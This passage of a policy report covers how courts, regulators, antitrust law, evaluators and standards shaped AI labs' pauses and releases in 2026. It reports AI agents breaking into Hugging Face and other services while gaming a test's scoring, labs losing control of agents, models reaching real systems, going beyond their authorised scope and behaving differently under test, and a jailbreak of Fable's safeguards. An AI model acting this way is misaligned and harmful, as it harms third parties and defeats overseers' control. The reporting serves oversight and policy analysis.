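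Cyber insurance gives some evidence that insurers can change behaviour. After losses from ransomware rose around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. They could learn from thousands of claims which precautions worked. Insurers have no comparable record for frontier models, and none is publicly known to have delayed one. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer.

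### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have unusual power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI first proposed to end its non-profit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after talks with Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, who accepted a revised version in October 2025. Former employees and other critics had also objected, but only the attorneys general could have sued on the charity's behalf with the authority of a state.

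Their conditions preserved the Foundation's control of the board and its safety committee's power to halt a release. The memorandum with the California Attorney General adds several ways to check on the company.

- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the safety committee an effective right to approve safety and security decisions.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors, or a move out of California.
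- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review those major changes, at the Foundation's expense.

California can probably enforce these terms. Both sides signed the memorandum, which sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and ends only if both agree. It sets no fines, so the state would have to ask a judge to order compliance. Delaware put its conditions in a statement of no objection instead of a contract, but Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she would sue if she had to (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025).

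The harder problem is that the conditions protect powers but don't require anyone to use them. California could sue for breach of the memorandum if OpenAI abolished the committee's right to halt a release. But if the committee kept that right and approved a dangerous model, the state would have to prove that directors had failed in their duty to the mission, and a judge would probably hesitate to overrule them on a technical question.

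OpenAI has met at least one condition, which required it to appoint a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano weeks before the deadline, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the condition but calls it the bare minimum. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that claim, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, had its own staff.

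### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested, without proper oversight, models it knew were dangerous. It also discloses that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta obtained that admission despite what he calls stonewalling. The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

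The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may not show whether the 2025 memorandum is enforceable. But a public nuisance claim has an advantage over most private suits, because the state can bring it on behalf of everyone at risk. The claim also concerns testing before release, which few other laws cover.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, injunctions, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more. OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking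 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

Officials from 15 states had already told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter could not force OpenAI to comply. They also told the company to preserve its records, and a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in court.

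### When a broken safety promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers. It considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. Suppose a developer advertises that it monitors every test of its models, but the monitors were off. The FTC would have to show that the claim was false and that it mattered to customers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter, though the company could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased models.

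A company is in a stronger legal position if it openly changes a promise than if it secretly breaks it. For example, the FTC could act if Anthropic broke its pledge to pause training while the pledge was still in force, but not simply because Anthropic withdrew the pledge. A rule against deception can therefore lead companies to promise less.

The FTC's usual remedy is a settlement order that can last 20 years. A first deception often carries no fine, but each later violation of the order can cost more than $50,000. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC can also make a company withdraw a model. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. But the FTC can cancel an order early, as it did in December 2025 with a year-old order against the AI writing service Rytr,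 citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since that summer. Two weeks later it sent legally binding demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency intended to question senior executives under oath. When Keith (2026) reported on the case in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should pay for any harm when agents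 they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

### When rivals may agree to wait

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, could make it illegal for AI companies to agree on a delay. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal outright, including those to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a slowdown as a limit on output, and that safety is unlikely to excuse an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production.

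Developers' risk depends on what they agree to do. The assessments below are approximate because no court has ruled on such an agreement.

| What rivals agree to do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and software flaws | Low |
| Design a common safety test, with each company free to decide what to do about the results | Fairly low |
| Hold back any model that fails the test | Uncertain |
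| Release nothing before June, or limit the size of training runs | High |

A 1978 US Supreme Court case suggests that concern for safety may not excuse an agreement to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who defend a delay by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

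AI companies might do better to argue that a delay is part of producing something customers want. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* contrasts his view with that of John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who believes the companies hurt their case by calling for a slowdown. He thinks they should have stressed joint safety procedures and presented later releases merely as a consequence.

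The companies asked for protection from antitrust law. Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, perhaps through "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

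Officials of both parties were sceptical of an exemption. Ferguson said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now leads antitrust enforcement there, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Companies can also describe a plan to the department and ask whether it would sue. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

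These lawyers are probably right about rivals sharing test methods or warning one another of attacks, but they are less convincing about rivals jointly delaying a release. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the government's 2014 guidance on cybersecurity, which Woodward cited as a model, covers technical information and does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates. The general guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have helped, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them when AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* appeared.

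A friendly government would not remove the risk, because customers can also sue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four subscribers, who claim that an agreement to slow development reduces the value of what they pay for. Successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for three months, the $120 million loss would become $360 million in damages. But the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement. A developer may lawfully decide on its own to wait, even after hearing that its rivals are worried.

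This creates a problem for the assurance game, in which each developer would wait if it trusted the others to wait. The most useful promise, "we will wait if you wait", also looks the most like an illegal agreement. An outside evaluator that published its findings about every developer would be legally safer, since each company could read the findings and decide separately. A law requiring a delay would be safest, and American law lets competitors lobby for one together.

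An exemption would have its own drawbacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Companies have misused cooperation on safety and the environment before. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in 2021 because they and Daimler had worked together on cleaning diesel exhaust and then agreed not to clean it better than the law required. AI developers with a broad exemption could agree to keep their safeguards at the legal minimum. An American exemption would also not protect them in Europe, where they sell the same models.

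### Court time and release time

| Case | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Cameo and OpenAI | 24 days from the suit to a temporary order |
| Authors and Anthropic | About a year from the suit to a settlement |
| Musk and OpenAI | 21 months from the federal suit to the verdict |
| The FTC and Facebook | Seven years from the first order to the fine |

Developers release models much faster than courts act. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In those two days, a plaintiff would have had to find a lawyer, gather evidence of likely harm and persuade a judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, either before California sued over the July breach or only shortly afterwards. The chance that a court acts in time to stop any one release is close to zero unless the developer announces its plans well in advance.

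Courts are more likely to change practices that last from one model to the next. An order about how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents would apply to later models, even if it took two years to obtain. Developers can also respond before a verdict, as OpenAI did when it added parental controls a month after the Raine family sued.

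## Do academics, independent evaluators and standards bodies affect decisions?

Academics, independent evaluators and standards bodies can rarely give orders, but they can influence a decision by supplying evidence that a more powerful institution acts on, by defining what counts as adequate, or by making a problem common knowledge. When a problem is common knowledge, everyone knows about it and knows that the others know too, so nobody can easily claim to be unaware of it.

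Evidence from academics helped shape California's SB 53. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a panel on frontier AI. In June 2025 the panel recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. The next month Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, added transparency and incident-reporting duties to SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September. The order of events suggests the panel mattered, but Newsom had chosen its leaders and may have wanted a milder bill all along.

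The evaluator METR, a small non-profit then named ARC Evals, helped define which safeguards count as adequate. In 2023 it promoted the idea that developers should commit in advance to the safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic adopted this approach in September 2023, the companies at the Seoul summit followed, and SB 53 made it compulsory in California in January 2026.

A one-sentence statement in May 2023 did the most to make extreme risks from AI common knowledge. It compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories included leading academics and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. About a week later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the Bletchley Park summit. He had met the three company heads six days before the statement, so the statement probably made the summit easier to justify rather than giving him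 the idea.

### Academia's small share of frontier AI

Universities build few of the models that governments worry about. Stanford HAI's 2026 index attributes more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025 to industry. Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies owned 80% of the computing power in AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 high-end GPUs in 2024, while OpenAI used more than 300 times as many to train Astra.

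Researchers have moved to industry too. In 2011, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada were about equally likely to take jobs in companies and universities. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% to universities, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford index. Academics can study open-weight models freely, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

Academics have more influence as advisers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, which came out in February with backing from about 30 countries. It summarises the evidence without recommending policies, so that governments that disagree about regulation can all accept it.

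This neutrality also makes the report's effect hard to trace. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and no government appears to have delayed a model because of it.

In September 2026, more than 20 scientists from universities and companies published a paper on automated AI research. According to Exame, some of their tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Developers will find this warning harder to dismiss because some of their own scientists helped write it. But Dario Amodei and several departing researchers called for slower development in the same month, so the paper's effect is hard to isolate.

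Advisers also have to convince the people they advise. A senator who answered Mackenzie and colleagues' questionnaire said he could not understand every issue without help from outside groups. He asks each group to tell him who disagrees with it, and discounts its view if he later discovers a major objection it left out. Another respondent, who prepares policy options at an AI research institute, reported minimal influence even within the institute.

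### Who pays evaluators and who lets them in

Independent evaluators can examine unreleased models, but only on terms they negotiate with the developer.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | The developer | METR, after the developer's redactions |
| Redwood Research | Mainly donors | The developer | Redwood, within any confidentiality terms |
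| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | The developer | Apollo, after the developer's redactions |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | The developer | The institute, within its agreements with developers |

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Developers therefore have no fee to withhold, but they can refuse METR further access. Government funding doesn't remove this dependence on developers, since UK AISI also needs their consent, but it could pay for more staff. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the tasks in President Trump's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year.

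Evaluators' access varies widely. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was more rushed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

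Outside testing can itself cause harm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that misconfigured outside tests led Claude models to reach other organisations' real systems in 2026, and that METR is investigating the incident.

### What METR changed at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so the review could not affect that decision.

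In a later, larger assessment, from mid-August to late October, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and guessed that help from AI explained much of the increase. It found no convincing sign that a shortage of data or computing power would slow this progress within 12 months, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

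In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety framework. Five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this decision on the models it expected to build, not on those it had.

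METR may have hastened that decision, since Anthropic had received its findings before METR published them. But Anthropic had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic would probably have made the same decision soon without METR. At the end of November, Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei presented this as a proactive step towards a higher safety standard. The timing alone cannot show that METR contributed to the delay.

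METR's effect on outsiders is clearer. Mowshowitz wrote that the findings led many people to expect faster progress, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying similar things. Results from released models had left room for doubt about the acceleration, which was much easier to see once METR included unreleased models.

However, readers had to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the details could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable if the danger is developers racing each other, but the redactions prevent rivals and regulators from checking the findings.

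### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its case for them on three weaknesses of testing only the finished model.

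- The model may already have caused harm inside the company.
- The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.
- The model may recognise a test and behave differently.

Apollo wants to do this work, so it stands to benefit from the argument. But the Hugging Face breach supports the argument, because the breach happened during development and no test of a finished model could have prevented it.

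Anthropic started with Accenture, a consulting firm, and pays for its work directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but it could lose a valuable partner by publishing a damaging report.

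METR is a more independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published principles for assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

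| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof before publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
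| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers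 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Employees may also hesitate to help outside evaluators. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with such evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Evaluators can inspect computer records without employees' help, but may not know which ones to ask for.

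Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. That judgement seems fair. The evaluators have useful work to do, and some of their terms are better than the criticism suggests. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

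Transluce will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. This may be the pilot's most important term, because it lets an evaluator report alarming findings about an unreleased model to a body that can halt a release, even when the evaluator cannot tell the public. But Transluce's six weeks began only in December, and Apollo's team will stay for four months, so OpenAI could release another model before Apollo finishes.

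Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would also require government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models, and would let regulators block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Evaluators would still only supply evidence, but a developer could no longer ignore it unless a regulator agreed.

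### How much an evaluator has to catch

Embedded evaluators could also help rivals trust each other. In the assurance game from the first section, a developer does better to delay if it is more than two thirds confident that its rival will delay too. Suppose it is only 60% confident. If an evaluator inside the rival company then reports finding no sign of racing, that could raise the developer's confidence above two thirds.

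Suppose the evaluator would detect half of all hidden races and never raises a false alarm. If it finds no race, the developer's confidence that there is none should rise from 60% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, which is enough for the developer to delay. If the evaluator's access is so limited that it would detect only a fifth of hidden races, that confidence rises to just 65%, and the developer still races.

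The other developer needs to know roughly how much the evaluator could have caught, even though the evaluator doesn't have to catch everything. This is why an evaluator's right to say what access it lacked matters even when it cannot publish its evidence. But none of OpenAI's four assessors is currently assigned to check whether the company is keeping a promise to wait.

### How a standard becomes a legal duty

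A technical standard is a voluntary document that sets out how to do something, such as test a product or manage its risks. It gains legal weight when a law refers to it. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure it.

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard for a legal requirement.

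2. A committee of experts drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.

3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

4. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

A company can ignore the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. Most companies prefer the standard because it is cheaper and less risky.

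In 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the committees drafting them missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The change became law in July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and moved the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. The committees have no authority over the law, but their lateness contributed to this 16-month delay. Companies had also lobbied for a postponement, so the EU might have granted a shorter one even if the standards had been on time.

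Those duties apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For frontier models, the EU uses a code of practice as a temporary substitute for standards. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while Meta has to show this another way.

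The safety chapter requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. This gives evaluators a stronger position in Europe than under the voluntary Accord. A developer could still choose a friendly evaluator, so the AI Office would have to check who is qualified.

Voluntary standards have some legal force in the United States as well. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 encourages companies to follow the AI risk framework of NIST, the federal standards agency, by giving those that do a defence against some claims.

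Companies have a large say in what standards require, because they can afford to send experts to years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that 55% of the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Committees need some of these experts, since few other people know how developers build and test their models. But if a committee wrote a weak standard, companies that followed it would still be presumed to comply with the law.

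Standards can also become obsolete before they take effect. Watney gives the example of alignment research in training data. Two or three years ago, safety researchers generally favoured including it so that models would understand what people wanted. Many now want to leave it out, because it can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A standard requiring the earlier practice could now be making models more dangerous, whereas one requiring developers to test for evasion and report the results would still be useful.

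## Who shaped the pauses and withdrawn releases of 2026?

From June to November 2026, AI companies held back a model or stopped some of their training at least nine times. The US government forced or requested the first two, and as far as the public record shows, the companies made the other decisions themselves. Decision tracing can sometimes show which outsiders influenced a decision. "None known" in the table means no public document shows any outside influence.

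| Case | Dates and length | Who decided | Trigger | Outside bodies before and after | Did a rival change its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July (19 days) | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Amazon's report of a way round the safeguards | Before: Amazon and at least five other companies. After: CAISI | Possibly OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 |
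| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) | OpenAI, at the government's request | Capabilities similar to those of Mythos | Before: two White House offices, Commerce Department. After: CAISI | None known |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks, over by 18 August; largest run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | Before: Hugging Face. After: CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research | None known |
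| Delay and restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September (27 days); limits on hacking skills continued | OpenAI | Tests could not rule out the Critical level | Before: none known. After: White House informed, outside tests planned | None known |
| Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests and some training | "Several weeks", mostly over by 31 August | Anthropic | Its models entered or acted on real systems during tests | Before: UK AISI, for one incident. After: METR review planned | None known |
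| Delay of a Meta Muse model | Disclosed by 15 September, length unknown | Meta | Unspecified safety and security concerns | None known | None known |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October (11 days) | OpenAI | An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | None known | No, Anthropic and Google went ahead |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September, permanent | OpenAI | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None known | None known |
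| Postponement of Anthropic's next training run | From late November, at least six weeks | Anthropic | A higher safety standard, according to its chief executive | Before: METR | None known |

### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5, which had strong hacking skills and was available only to selected partners. Fable used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and officials had not objected. Officials quickly changed their position.

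1. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

2. On 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it refused.

3. At 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees.

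4. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

The Commerce Department made the decision, but it probably would not have acted that week without Amazon's report, because officials had known about the release in advance and changed their minds within a day of the calls. The department had no general power to recall a model, so it relied on export law, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even inside the United States. The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too.

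Amazon's motive is unclear. It was Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, and its main cloud provider, but also a competitor. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials helped prompt the report they then acted on. Either way, Amazon influenced a release without withholding any computing power.

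Anthropic's refusal probably mattered as well. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused." A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's side said it had 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received, but neither disputes that it refused to withdraw the model voluntarily.

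They also disagreed about the danger. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted. But officials may have worried less about those flaws than about what else people could do with a Mythos-class model once they got past its safeguards.

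To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the filter. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the controls altogether. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them.

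### How the government limited GPT-5.6

OpenAI changed its own plans while Fable was offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials would approve access customer by customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* adds that Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without agreement from more agencies.

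After CAISI tested the model, OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary. The official may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's model off the market.

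OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration when Anthropic's models went offline, so the Fable order did not start these talks. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This would explain both interventions without one having caused the other. But the order probably made the government's request harder for OpenAI to refuse.

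### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services.

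OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was narrower than the word implies. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking skills. The breach almost certainly came first. OpenAI restricted its research immediately after the breach, and Axios reports that an employee told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, so that finding may have prolonged the slowdown but did not start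 it.

OpenAI's public statements are less consistent. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it wrote that it had paused some training after the incident to strengthen its systems. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to prefer the August wording.

Hugging Face probably had more influence on this pause than any evaluator. Its disclosure came four days before OpenAI worked out what had happened, although OpenAI might eventually have found out by itself. OpenAI's safety committee oversaw the review, and the company brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike, as OpenAI (2026) announced in late July. These outside groups could affect the safeguards OpenAI adopted, but they arrived too late to cause its first restrictions.

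### Why OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, is the best explanation for the Astra delay. A day after deciding that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The White House did not ask for the pause. One of its officials told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

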